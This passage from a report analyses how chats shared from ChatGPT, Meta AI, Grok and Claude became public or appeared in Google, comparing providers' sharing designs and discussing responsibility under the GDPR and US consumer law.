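People can share a conversation intentionally and still misjudge who might see it. Someone may want an audience and picture a few hundred strangers in an app, without considering that an employer could find the conversation through Google.

### What users told journalists

Very few people whose chats became public have said on record what they expected. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg has created the saddest place on the internet* (2025) describes the largest attempt to ask them. Its reporter contacted more than 20 people whose posts she had seen in Meta's Discover feed. The only one who replied had asked for advice about repairing a car and had not meant to make the chat public.

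*Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) describes two Grok users who spoke to Forbes. One was a journalist who had used Grok for routine work and didn't know that pressing "share" would let people find the chat through Google. The other was an AI researcher who had shared a summary with colleagues and was surprised that Google had indexed it. Nolan and eWeek mention the same two people, so their articles don't add any cases.

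All three said they hadn't intended what happened. The Claude user who denied posting a link also had a chat exposed to strangers against their will, but the denial is about how the link spread rather than what the user had understood.

These three accounts are believable, but we can't generalise from them. Even if only half of all affected users had been mistaken, there would be a one in eight chance that three picked at random would all say they had been. These three weren't picked at random, and users who were mortified may not answer a reporter, while those who posted on purpose may see no reason to. People also have a motive to describe an embarrassing post as an accident, but that motive was weak here, because a question about a car isn't embarrassing and the journalist said the Grok chat contained nothing that shouldn't have been there.

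The table also doesn't fully account for the two Grok users. Forbes found that Grok showed no notice, so they couldn't have misread or skipped one. The researcher's expertise in AI didn't help, since nothing in the sharing process showed who would be able to see the chat. Users who followed the news might even have been worse informed. Martin reports that while OpenAI was withdrawing its checkbox, Grok's account on X claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). Some X users had been warning since January 2025 that Google was indexing Grok chats, but someone sending a summary to colleagues would have had to see those posts to know.

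No ChatGPT user whose chat turned up in Google seems to have given a comparable account. Such an account would be useful because ChatGPT users had a box to tick and could have explained why they ticked it. Willison writes that a "material volume" of users had published their chats inadvertently. OpenAI was more cautious in the statement he quotes, saying that the feature created too many opportunities for accidents but giving no number.

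### The case that people meant to publish

The case that users shared their chats deliberately is stronger than most of the coverage suggested. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo for its *PSA* article that a chat reached the feed only after the user tapped "share" and then "post". Most of the posts were also the sort of thing people like to show others. Business Insider hated the feed but conceded that most of it was silly pictures, along with recipe requests and questions about how to use the app.

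The argument is even stronger for ChatGPT. A person who only wanted to send a chat to a friend had no reason to tick the empty box, so those who ticked it may have wanted what it offered.

Some users wanted their chats to appear in Google. On LinkedIn and the forum BlackHatWorld, marketers discussed creating and sharing Grok chats about their own products so that Google would list them. The head of an SEO agency showed Forbes how one business had used Grok to influence search results for PhD dissertation writing services. Martin also thinks that security engineers and other professional testers probably started some of the chats about drugs and bombs. A tester might well share the result with colleagues or post it as proof, but sharing a Grok chat doesn't mean the tester wanted it in Google.

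Most of the ChatGPT links that Mollaeefar and colleagues tried after the story broke still worked. People who had misunderstood what they were sharing might be expected to withdraw their chats once they heard about the problem, so the working links could mean that users had shared them deliberately. But the users may instead have missed the news or forgotten that they'd made a link.

Even if nearly everyone understood ChatGPT's box, a large share of the chats in Google could still have been there by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people each share a chat and 20 of them tick the box because they want it in Google. If 2% of the other 980 tick it by mistake, that adds about 20 more, so about half of the listed chats are mistakes. The commentators who found the box perfectly clear and the journalists who found pages of apparent accidents could therefore both have been right.

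### Can we tell from the chat itself?

Most claims that users were mistaken are inferences from what those users wrote. SiliconANGLE (2025) took the personal content of Meta AI chats as a sign that users hadn't meant to make them widely accessible. Android Authority wrote that many users "seem to think" that the share button saves a chat privately, but it didn't quote a user who thought so. In response to Meta's claim that users knew what they were doing, the Mozilla Foundation pointed to posts about medical issues and work problems.

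The inference is reasonable for many posts, since most people don't want strangers to read about their illnesses. But it can fail in several ways.

The details in a chat may be false. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that 15 had altered or held back information to protect themselves. One had named a college she didn't attend, and another had given fake names. A confession with altered facts may be safe to publish, and a reader can't see the changes. The researchers also read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension. The context was sometimes unclear, and it could be hard to tell whether a name was real.

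People also publish painful things on purpose. Business Insider saw posts about grief in the feed, and Facebook users write similar posts when they want sympathy or company.

Mundane chats may also have been shared by mistake. The only Meta AI user who answered Business Insider had asked about his car, and reporters would probably not have picked that post as a likely accident. 404 Media found many requests for LinkedIn posts among the indexed ChatGPT chats. The users meant to publish those posts, but they may not have wanted colleagues to know that ChatGPT wrote them. Three of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about others finding out that they had used AI for tasks such as homework or emails.

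Intimate content can also end up in a shared chat for reasons unrelated to the decision to share it. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 American users who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most didn't believe that it cared about them as a person would, but its understanding and helpful answers still led them to reveal more than they otherwise would have. Someone might reveal more than usual on a bad evening, then share the chat a week later for one useful answer near the end. They could know exactly who can open the link and still have forgotten what is in the first ten messages. A clearer notice about the audience wouldn't prevent that mistake.

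Whether a post could have been useful to a reader is a better clue to misunderstanding than whether it was embarrassing. Mozilla found calendar reminders in the Discover feed, and Business Insider saw a request for a reminder to cancel a subscription. It's hard to think of an audience for either. Passwords are stronger evidence, and so are cryptocurrency wallet keys, because a stranger with a working key can take the money. Nolan says wallet keys reportedly appeared in Claude chats in July 2026. Some of these could be dummy keys from a programming exercise, but a person who publishes a real one has almost certainly made a mistake.

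Business Insider's reporter heard two audio posts on the feed in which people didn't seem to realise that the app was listening. In one, someone was discussing shifts with a co-worker. The other sounded like an accidental call from a phone in a pocket, with Meta AI interrupting to offer suggestions. People who didn't know they were being recorded presumably didn't decide to publish the recording, but Meta said that publishing took two further taps. Either those taps were also accidental, or the phone's owner found the recording later and posted it as a joke.

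### Willison's argument about the wording

In August 2025, many people on X and the discussion site Hacker News were baffled that anyone could misunderstand ChatGPT's checkbox. Willison thought the confusion was justified and gave three separate reasons.

His main reason is that the text required too much knowledge. He says "discoverable" is jargon and "web searches" only helps people who already understand a good deal. They have to know that a page with an unguessable address is still open to anyone who has the address, and that "web search" means Google and its competitors, not a search box inside ChatGPT. He says they also need a rough idea of how search engines build their indexes, and need to know that a site like ChatGPT can keep its pages out of them.

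This list is too long, because people can understand "strangers may find this in Google" without knowing what an index is. But Willison is right to include unguessable addresses, because users need to know about them to understand what the checkbox was for. A user who doesn't know that a page can be open to anyone yet hard to find may conclude from the heading "Public link created" that the chat is already public and that the checkbox makes no difference.

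His second reason is that users don't read. They want to finish what they're doing, and many have learned to click yes on any prompt. This is surely true of a lot of people, but it explains the Meta AI case much better than the ChatGPT one. The main path through Meta AI's screens ended in a public post. In ChatGPT, the quickest way to share a chat was to press "Copy link" and leave the box unticked, so inattentive users should mostly have been safe, unless years of accepting terms and conditions had taught them to tick every box they see.

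The third reason is that some users may have read the checkbox's wording correctly but not believed it. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it to appear in Google, so a sensible user might decide that the box can't mean that. If this happened often, better wording alone would not have solved the problem, which supports Willison's conclusion that OpenAI was right to remove the option.

Willison also uses Meta AI to argue that clear wording isn't enough, but his example doesn't show this, because the people who posted by accident in the spring may never have seen the wording he praises. His screenshot of the sharing window, whose text he calls "top notch", is from August, while the press reports he cites of people posting by accident are from June. Meta added a warning in between, and he admits that the text may have changed.

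Willison doesn't work through the other phrases that users met, but several of them have a second reading that a reasonable person could choose:

| Wording | What it meant in practice | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Share" (Meta AI, before the June warning) | Start a post to the public feed | Send this to someone I'll choose, or save a copy |
| "Public link created" (ChatGPT) | Anyone who has the address can open the page | The chat is public now, whatever I do with the box |
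| "Make this chat discoverable" (ChatGPT) | Search engines may list the page | My friend will be able to find it, or I will |
| "Allows it to be shown in web searches" (ChatGPT) | Strangers may see it in Google or Bing | ChatGPT may use it when it searches the web |
| "Anyone with the link" (Bard, and nearly the same on Claude) | Everyone who gets hold of the address | The people I send it to |

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people, eight of whom thought that ChatGPT answered questions by searching the internet or a database. One believed that other users' conversations were part of its knowledge. Someone who believed this could take "shown in web searches" to mean that ChatGPT would use the chat for its own searches, and so see sharing as a contribution to ChatGPT.

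"Share" is the vaguest of these phrases because it names no audience. "Anyone with the link" is literally accurate, but people misunderstand it when they assume the link will stay where they sent it. ChatGPT's text falls somewhere in between. "Make this chat discoverable" was easy to misunderstand on its own, but the smaller grey line underneath ruled out most harmless interpretations. If misreading was common, it was probably because people read the first line and skipped the second.

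### What researchers have asked chatbot users

Zhang and colleagues came close to answering this question in interviews they held in July and August 2023, two years before the exposures. Their script included questions for anyone who had used ChatGPT's shared links. The interviewer was to ask who the participant thought could see the content before asking whether they knew that anyone with the link could view and continue the conversation, so that the second question wouldn't give away the answer to the first. The last question was whether they could delete the link. The paper doesn't report what people said, perhaps because too few of the 19 participants had used the feature.

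The paper does report what the participants knew about a related setting, the opt-out from model training. ChatGPT trained its models on users' conversations unless they opted out, and 14 of the 19 participants had never heard of this option. When the interviewers asked them to look for it, nearly all found a switch that also turned off their chat history, but nobody found the form that would have let them opt out and keep it. So regular users can be quite wrong about what happens to their conversations. We can't tell from this whether they also misunderstood share links, which involve a person they have in mind rather than a process inside a company.

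More recent studies have the same gap. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 American adults in June and July 2025, when the first exposures were in the news. Each participant read four short texts and judged which of eight facts about the writer, such as age, occupation or income, an AI model could work out. They did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to hide the fact in question, they succeeded 28% of the time. Nearly three quarters had at least a four-year degree, so lack of education is an unlikely explanation.

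The survey was about what a machine can infer and used artificial online comments. But the result suggests another mistake people could make when sharing a chat. Ruth might know that strangers could read hers and feel safe because she had left out her name, without noticing how much the rest of the text revealed about her. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Malki and colleagues, in which many users misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of training.

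The best recent evidence for inattention comes from a very small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). Ten computer science students spent an hour using a copy of ChatGPT's interface for ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising text. The materials contained names, addresses and social security numbers, but the researchers didn't mention that they were studying privacy. The students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for the personal details. A few days later, they did similar tasks with a panel that pointed out such details before they sent each message, and they became much more careful.

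These students presumably knew what a social security number is for, so in the first session they just weren't thinking about it. However, everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice may account for some of the change, and people may be careless with invented data because it can't harm a real person. The students also never shared a chat, but someone absorbed in sending a friend a good answer is in much the same state of mind.

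### What Facebook users got wrong

Researchers have compared the audiences Facebook users intended with the audiences their settings allowed. Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin (2012), in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, asked 65 users who should be able to see different kinds of information. They compared the answers with the users' settings and asked the users to confirm any conflicts. All 65 confirmed at least one. Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, asked 200 users about specific items they had posted. The settings matched what the user wanted only 37% of the time, and when they didn't match, the actual audience was almost always larger than the user expected.

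The Facebook figures of 63% and 100% can't be used to estimate how many people who share a chat get the audience wrong. A Facebook account holds years of posts, and someone with 300 items and a 1% chance of error on each has about a 95% chance of at least one error, while a chatbot user may share only one or two conversations. Many of the Facebook mismatches were also items that still had the default setting, which the user may never have thought about. Someone who shares a chat has just chosen to do so and usually knows who it's for, which should make errors less common.

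Grok is the closest parallel to those defaults, because xAI chose the audience and users had no setting to check. Meta's Discover feed resembles Facebook in another way, because posts carried the user's profile and were shown to many people. But Facebook users knew they were writing for other people, whereas Meta AI users were writing to a chatbot until they pressed "share", and had probably never used a chatbot with an audience before. I see no reason to expect fewer mistakes per post on Discover than on Facebook, and there may have been more.

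### The missing survey

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people whose chats became public. The Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to reveal how many users had unknowingly shared private information, but Meta couldn't have determined that number from its records of what people tapped, because they don't show what people believed. When Gizmodo asked why so many users might have posted by mistake, Meta's spokesperson didn't respond.

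Business Insider noticed that strangers sometimes replied to very personal posts to warn the user that everyone could see them. Meta could have used its records to count how many users deleted the post soon after such a reply. Quick deletions would suggest that the user had shared the post by mistake, though a user might also delete a deliberate post because the replies were unpleasant.

A proper survey would have to start from a random sample of everyone who had shared a chat, including people whose chats never reached Google, and not from the posts that caught a reporter's eye. For each chat it would ask:

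- who the user wanted to read it
- who the user thinks can open it now, and how those people might find it
- what the user remembers of the sharing window
- whether the user remembers what the earlier messages contain
- whether the user wants to keep the page up, now knowing who can read it.

For ChatGPT, the most useful comparison would be between people who ticked the box and people who left it empty. If both groups gave the same answers about who could find their chats, they had learned little from the box. The survey should take place within days of sharing, because people who have since read about the exposures can't reliably recall what they believed before.

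Only the provider could survey the people who shared chats, since outsiders can't contact those behind anonymous links. It could combine the survey with the kind of notice that Mozilla wanted Meta to send, as long as it asked people who they thought could read their chats before telling them who actually could.

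## Which sharing designs keep a chat with its intended readers?

A provider can make users' mistakes rarer or less harmful without knowing exactly what those users believed. Ruth wanted one person to read her chat, and several designs could have kept it from the forum's readers, Google, or both. By late 2026, the large chatbots used rather different designs.

### How seven chatbots share conversations

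The table relies on the providers' own help pages. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe how sharing worked in late 2026. Microsoft's page dates from August 2026, and those from Google and the AI search service Perplexity (*What is a Thread?*) date from April. xAI (2025) published its FAQ in May 2025, three months before the press reported on Grok's chats, so that row may be out of date. "Not stated" means that these pages don't mention the protection, which may still exist.

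| Service (personal accounts) | Who can open a shared chat | Are search engines asked to stay away? | Uploaded files | Expiry | Listing and revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anyone with the link | Pages are "not intended" for indexing; method not stated | Can be included | None | List in settings; delete one link or all |
| Claude | By default, invited people who sign in; optionally, anyone with the link | Yes, with noindex on public links | Left out | Unopened invitations lapse after 30 days; otherwise not stated | List in settings; switch off each chat |
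| Gemini | Anyone with the link | Not stated | Images included and downloadable; other files not stated | Six months by default | List in settings; delete one link or all |
| Grok | Anyone with the link | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | List on Grok's website; remove each link |
| Meta AI | Everyone, for posts to the feed; share links for text chats not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Posts on the user's profile; remove one or all |
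| Copilot | Anyone with the link | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the link | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Set the chat back to private; list of shared chats not stated |

Anthropic is the only one of the seven that names the instruction it gives to search engines. Google doesn't mention search engines in its instructions for sharing Gemini chats, but *Gemini*, a guide to the chatbot's settings from the campaign group Privacy International, warns that a link could end up online, where search engines could index it.

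xAI had given a similar warning before Grok's chats made the news. In its FAQ, it told users that a link they posted on social media might be indexed. But few people read an FAQ before sending a link to a colleague, and the warning didn't cover the links that, according to Fortune, Grok's website published itself.

*Delete Shared Links from Copilot*, a guide on a Windows user forum, describes a "Manage shared links" page in Copilot's privacy settings where users can revoke each link. It's unclear whether people can still publish text conversations from Meta AI. Meta tells users that their prompts are visible only to them and that any "vibes" (AI-generated videos) they post are public. But its removal instructions for the website still cover "public posts" and mention voice recordings that people have posted with a prompt.

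### Limiting who can open the page

Sharing only with named people who sign in gives the best protection. A crawler can't sign in as an invited reader, so neither Google nor the Internet Archive can read the chat. The person sharing it can also remove one reader without shutting out the others. On Claude, invited people can't copy the chat into their own accounts, although readers of a ChatGPT link can.

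Anthropic offers these invitations on every plan. Its Team and Enterprise plans are stricter, with no public links and no sharing outside the organisation unless an administrator allows it. ChatGPT's workspace links open only for members of the same workspace. Google (2026) introduced public Gemini links for work accounts, but they stay off until an administrator enables them. Employers have apparently insisted on closed sharing, while anyone can open a link shared from a personal Gemini account.

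Readers can still copy the text of a chat shared through a closed link. Ellen could paste the text of Ruth's chat into the forum, though that is harder to do absent-mindedly than pasting a link. Invitations also take more effort than public links. Ellen needs a Claude account under the exact email address Ruth typed, and Ruth can't send the invitation from the mobile app. If this becomes annoying, Ruth may switch to a public link.

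An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts. Someone who shares one chat a month and never deletes a link will have 36 pages open after three years, but only about six if each link closes after six months, as Gemini's do by default. DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* describes a 30-day limit for the search company's chat service. Claude's 30-day limit applies only to invitations that nobody has opened.

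A six-month expiry is too long to prevent the exposures described earlier, since Google listed some Claude chats that were only weeks old. Ellen would probably have read the chat within a week, so a seven-day link would have served Ruth just as well and given crawlers much less time to find it. However, an archive can copy a page on the day somebody posts the link, and the link's expiry doesn't remove that copy.

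A noindex instruction that crawlers can read would have prevented most of the exposures the press found in 2025, with almost no inconvenience to people who were only sending a link to a friend. It doesn't affect archives or people who already have the address, and it can fail without anyone noticing. A provider could check for failures by posting a few harmless test chats on public pages and searching for them every week.

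### Helping people choose the right audience

By OpenAI's account, chats shared from ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 were closed to search engines by default, and users had to opt in to make a link searchable. These are sensible safeguards, and Ravindra Baviskar of the security company Sophos told Business Standard that shared chats should have both. The weakness in ChatGPT's design was that the opt-in appeared in the window people used to send a chat to a friend.

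Publishing should therefore be a separate action that Ruth would never see when sending Ellen a link. Google already separates the two for Gems, customised versions of Gemini that users can share. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* lists "Anyone with the link" and "Public" as different levels of access, and only the second lets people find the Gem through a Google search. Users can also share a Gem with named people and set a date for each person's access to end. Google could presumably offer the same choices for Gemini chats, which are likely to be more personal than a Gem's instructions.

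Requiring a separate action to publish a chat doesn't rule out accidental sharing. In Make Tech Easier's *Master These Tricks to Keep Your Meta AI Chats Private*, the writer admits to tapping Meta's sharing buttons by accident. An obvious "Undo" button after publication would help, as would a label on the chat for as long as it stayed public. The label would also respond to the Mozilla Foundation's complaint that Meta's app lacked familiar signs that a chat was going public.

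A preview can show who will see the chat, what they will see, or both. Copilot's preview window shows which messages the link will include, which should help someone who has forgotten how the conversation began. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini also let users share a single answer. If Ruth had mentioned her illness in a separate, earlier message, she could have left it out and sent Ellen only the advice about her employees.

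A preview of the audience would show users who can read a chat before they share it. Claude's sharing window comes close, because it lists the people with access. For a public link, the window could show this message: "Ellen can read this. So can anyone she sends it to, without signing in. We ask search engines not to list it." That would correct a user who thought only Ellen could open the link. It wouldn't help someone who pressed "Copy link" without reading the message, and users still wouldn't know whether Ellen would pass the link on.

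Previews also become misleading if the shared page changes later. OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether this can happen with company accounts. Its general instructions warn that a workspace link can include messages added after sharing, but the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says new messages are not added automatically. An employee who has read only the FAQ might add something confidential to a chat they had already shared.

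### Scanning for personal details

Before creating a link, a provider could search the chat for names, addresses, passwords and other sensitive details, and offer to remove them from the snapshot. None of the seven providers describes such a scan in its sharing instructions. A scan would be most useful for long conversations, which people are unlikely to reread in full.

Researchers have mostly tried removing details earlier, when the user sends a message to the chatbot. This can make the answer worse, because the chatbot may need those details. But by the time Ruth shares her chat, the chatbot has already answered, and Ellen knows which bakery it is, so Ruth can remove the bakery's name without losing anything.

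The main problem is that a scan would miss some private data, as the AI model that Mollaeefar and colleagues tested often did. A user who sees "no personal details found" may share a chat more freely than one who sees no message. It would be better to list what the scan found and warn the user that the list may be incomplete. The scan should also cover the chatbot's answers and any files, since either could repeat what the user had removed from a message.

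### Reminders of old links

Most providers give users a list of their shared links, but users have to remember that they shared something before they look for it. A provider could email them twice a year with the titles of the chats they are still sharing and a button to turn off all the links. None of the seven providers mentions a reminder like this in its sharing instructions.

Reminders would also correct some reasonable but wrong guesses about what disables a link. On Meta AI, deleting every chat leaves the public posts in place. On ChatGPT, neither locking a conversation nor opting out of model training affects existing links. On Gemini, deleting any part of a shared chat also deletes the public link, as most people would probably expect.

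Administrators can make the same mistake for a whole company. Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off* warns that switching off public links for Gemini prevents new ones but leaves existing ones open until someone deletes them in the app. Changing this setting after a leak therefore wouldn't end the leak. Switching off external sharing in Claude also removes access from outsiders who already have it, and switching it back on doesn't restore their access.

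A reminder comes too late for anything that an archive or a reader has already copied. But it is easy to add, and unlike a better sharing window, it would help people who shared their chats years ago.

### Do warnings change what people do?

In a recent experiment by Nezhad and colleagues, ten students became more careful once they had a privacy panel. The panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing a name, an email or postal address, a phone number, a social security number or a date of birth. The student could replace each detail with a label, make it vaguer or swap it for a fake one. Students could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

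The researchers left health and financial details out of the panel to see whether students would protect anything it hadn't flagged. Students did some of the protection manually, which suggests that they were doing more than clicking through the highlighted items. That is encouraging for a scan before sharing, which will also miss things. But the researchers wrote the tasks and built the panel to recognise every detail of the chosen kinds in them. A real scan would be less reliable, and users might learn to ignore it after a few unnecessary warnings.

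The same three researchers studied longer-term learning in a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). They surveyed ten students at least a week before the chatbot sessions and again at least a week afterwards, asking what counts as sensitive information, how important it is to protect it and what a ChatGPT user can do to protect it. The panel, the tasks and the timetable match those of the first study, so these are probably the same ten students rather than a second group that confirms the result.

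Both papers qualitatively analyze what the students did and said, so neither gives an effect size that a provider could use to predict how many mistakes a panel would prevent. With ten participants, any percentage would be very uncertain.

An earlier field trial by Yang Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who led *Beyond PII*) tested Facebook prompts that encouraged people to think about a post's content and audience before publishing. Posting on Facebook is closer to sharing a chat, because the user is about to show something to other people. But Facebook users write their posts for an audience, whereas Ruth wrote her messages for a chatbot, so any effect of such prompts on her could be larger or smaller than on Facebook users.

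None of these studies tested share links. The closest evidence comes from Meta's warning of June 2025, after which Business Insider found far fewer text conversations in the Discover feed. The warning may not have caused the drop, because Meta may have changed which posts the feed displayed at about the same time, and people had just read a week of alarming news about the feed. Until someone runs a proper trial, the case for changing the defaults is stronger than the case for adding warnings, because a noindex instruction works the same way whether or not the user reads anything.

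### What safer sharing costs

Most of these designs make publishing slightly harder for people who want strangers to read their chats. A separate publishing page seems to add little work. In the earlier invented example, 20 people published a chat on purpose and about 20 by mistake. If the extra page took each willing publisher half a minute, they would spend ten minutes in total, and preventing even one of the mistakes would probably justify that.

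Closed sharing doesn't work for a programmer who wants help from a forum and can't invite everybody on it by email, so public links need to remain available. If those links expire, forum answers that rely on the shared chats become useless. A provider could let users turn off the expiry date for the few chats they mean to keep online.

OpenAI meant its experiment to help people find useful conversations. Without such an option, some good answers never reach the people searching for them. The loss is probably modest for simple questions, since someone who wants to know how to bleed a radiator can ask a chatbot about their own. It's greater for long conversations in which a user corrected the chatbot's mistakes, tried its suggestions and reported what finally worked, because a new chat won't reproduce them. But long conversations are also more likely to contain private data, so their users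 have more to check before publishing.

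## Who is responsible when a shared chat becomes public?

Several people and companies had a part in exposing Ruth's chat. She made the link, Ellen posted it, the chatbot's provider left the page open, and Google listed it. After the real exposures, the providers said their users were responsible, and Google said the providers were. Like Google, most critics blamed the providers.

### What each side says

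Providers say that users chose to share. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts and OpenAI's Dane Stuckey both stressed that users had opted in. Jacobs reports in *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* that in July 2026 Anthropic also attributed the exposure to users' actions, not to a system failure.

In MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, a Google spokesperson said that site owners have "full control over whether they are indexed by search engines".

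Critics say a default that users can't foresee is a design failure. "Users cannot secure a risk they do not know exists," Ravindra Baviskar of Sophos told Business Standard. Luiza Jarovsky, who researches manipulative design, wrote of Meta's feed that the company hadn't cared how much its users understood about technology, The Week reported. Carissa Véliz objected to OpenAI's experiment itself. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* quotes her as saying that technology companies use the public as "guinea pigs", trying things out to see whether anyone complains.

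These positions can all be true. Ruth chose to share, and the provider controlled whether Google could list the page. The disagreement is over whether someone who shares a chat with one person has accepted every other audience the page might reach.

### Who knew, and who could have prevented it?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. But people can only avoid a danger they know about, so it also matters who knew about the danger.

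| | Did they know a search engine could list the page? | What could they have done? |
|---|---|---|
| The user (Ruth) | Often only if the sharing window made it clear | Copy the useful answer into an email |
| The recipient (Ellen) | Probably not | Ask Ruth before posting the link |
| The provider | Yes, or could easily have found out | Use a noindex instruction that crawlers can read, and test it |
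| The search engine | Yes, at least since the Bard episode of 2023 | Refuse to list addresses that look like shared chats |

The strongest reason to hold providers responsible is that they knew shared chats could appear in search results. xAI had mentioned search engines in its FAQ. Forbes publicly warned Anthropic about the weakness of robots.txt in September 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google*, yet Claude chats were back in search results ten months later.

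Providers could also have prevented the listings with the least effort. An engineer might need a day to add a noindex instruction and check that it works. If a million users each spent two minutes finding out how search engines treat share links, they would need about 33,000 hours in total, or some 17 years of full-time work.

Google is less responsible than the providers because it can't tell from a chat's address whether the user wanted an audience. Some ChatGPT users did want one, and ticked the box to make their chats discoverable for that reason. But when someone searches within a single website, Google could stop listing the bare addresses of pages it isn't allowed to read. This would have hidden most of the Claude chats, but it would also have made the leak harder to notice.

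The case against users is strongest when the provider told them what would happen. Android Authority was more forgiving of Meta than of Anthropic because Meta's users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer. ChatGPT also showed users a line of text about web searches.

Ellen is also partly responsible, because she could have taken a minute to ask Ruth before posting the link. It seems fair to hold Ellen mostly responsible for the forum's readers seeing the chat, since noindex wouldn't have kept them out, and the provider for people finding it through Google.

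### Does pressing "share" count as an intervention?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has a rule that fits this dispute unusually well. Article 25(2) requires a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data, to choose protective defaults. In particular, personal data must not by default become accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons". Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

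A provider could argue that pressing "share" is an intervention, since no page would exist without it. On a stricter reading of the rule, the user must have a chance to decide whether to make the page available to an indefinite audience. A person who makes a link for her sister hasn't decided whether the page should appear in Google's search results.

The stricter reading has better support. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) tell controllers to give people "the possibility to intervene before publishing" their data to an indefinite number of others. They single out search engines because data on the open internet can spread further than anyone first intended. Their examples of intervention are consenting to publication and using a privacy setting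 that controls public access.

The regulators accept in the guidelines that the form of the intervention can vary with the context, and a provider could argue that its "share" button is a privacy setting. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no court seems to have decided whether a share link meets the rule.

Article 25(1) also requires controllers to build data protection into their products. According to the EDPB, controllers must keep checking whether their safeguards work, and they can consider cost but can't use it to justify doing nothing. This may be a bigger problem for Anthropic than Article 25(2), because if it kept relying on the same robots.txt block after September 2025, it was relying on a safeguard that had visibly failed.

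Two Irish decisions come closest to the shared chats. In November 2022, the Data Protection Commission (2022), Ireland's privacy regulator, fined Meta €265 million for breaching both paragraphs of Article 25. Outsiders had used Facebook's search and contact-import tools to compile a large set of users' data. According to datenschutz notizen, the regulator also ordered changes to a default setting that let "Everyone" find a user. Nobody had broken into Facebook, so a chatbot provider can't fully defend itself by saying that a feature worked as designed.

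In 2023 the same regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default. Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data* lists breaches of both paragraphs of Article 25. According to The Irish Times' *TikTok motivates millions of children to skip privacy setting, Irish regulator finds* (2023), the regulator also criticised TikTok for "vague and opaque" language that didn't tell children how large their audience was.

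TikTok asked children to choose between "Go Private" and "Skip", and those who stayed public had pressed "Skip". According to Deceptive Patterns' *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited*, the regulator decided that the pop-up didn't offer a neutral choice and breached the GDPR's fairness requirement. A user's click therefore doesn't necessarily clear the company of responsibility, though regulators expect more care when the users are children.

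### What Lindqvist and Google Spain add

Ruth's click also can't count as an intervention by her two employees, whose jobs she discussed. On a very literal reading of Article 25(2), a provider would break the law whenever a user shared a chat that mentioned somebody else. It's more plausible that the user takes on some of the responsibility.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made web pages about her fellow volunteers without asking them, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working part-time. The Court held that data protection law covered the pages, and that the exception for purely personal activities doesn't apply when someone publishes data on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The mention of the foot injury counted as health data, which has extra protection.

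No court has applied *Lindqvist* to a shared chat. Ellen's case looks most like Lindqvist's, because she put other people's affairs on an open forum. Ruth only wrote to her sister, but she was writing about her staff and her business, so the exception for personal activities might not cover her either. In practice, a regulator would have little reason to pursue the sisters.

In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, a Spanish man wanted Google to stop showing old newspaper notices about his debts. The Court decided that Google was itself a controller, and that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results of a search for their name, as the EDPB summarises it. Google therefore can't pass every request on to the site owner, and one of Ruth's employees could ask Google directly.

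But the right covers only searches for a person's name, as the EDPB (2026) explains in a factsheet. A supplier who searched for the bakery's name could still find Ruth's chat, and so could a journalist who ran a site search for share links.

It is less clear whether a search engine must ever act before someone asks it to. Erdos (2020), in *The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines for search engines*, thinks the Court's wording may leave room for such a duty. He leaves the question open even for his own example, a website devoted to plainly illegal revenge pornography that people have repeatedly reported to the search engine. The case for such a duty is much weaker for shared chats, since most are lawful and harmless.

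Anyone who copies a public chat also needs their own legal basis for using the data, even if the user knew the chat was public. The EDPB makes this point about public data in general. This requirement weakens the argument that researchers may collect chats simply because users shared them voluntarily, although the GDPR has special provisions for research.

### The American cases about Google Buzz and Venmo

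The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives consumers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

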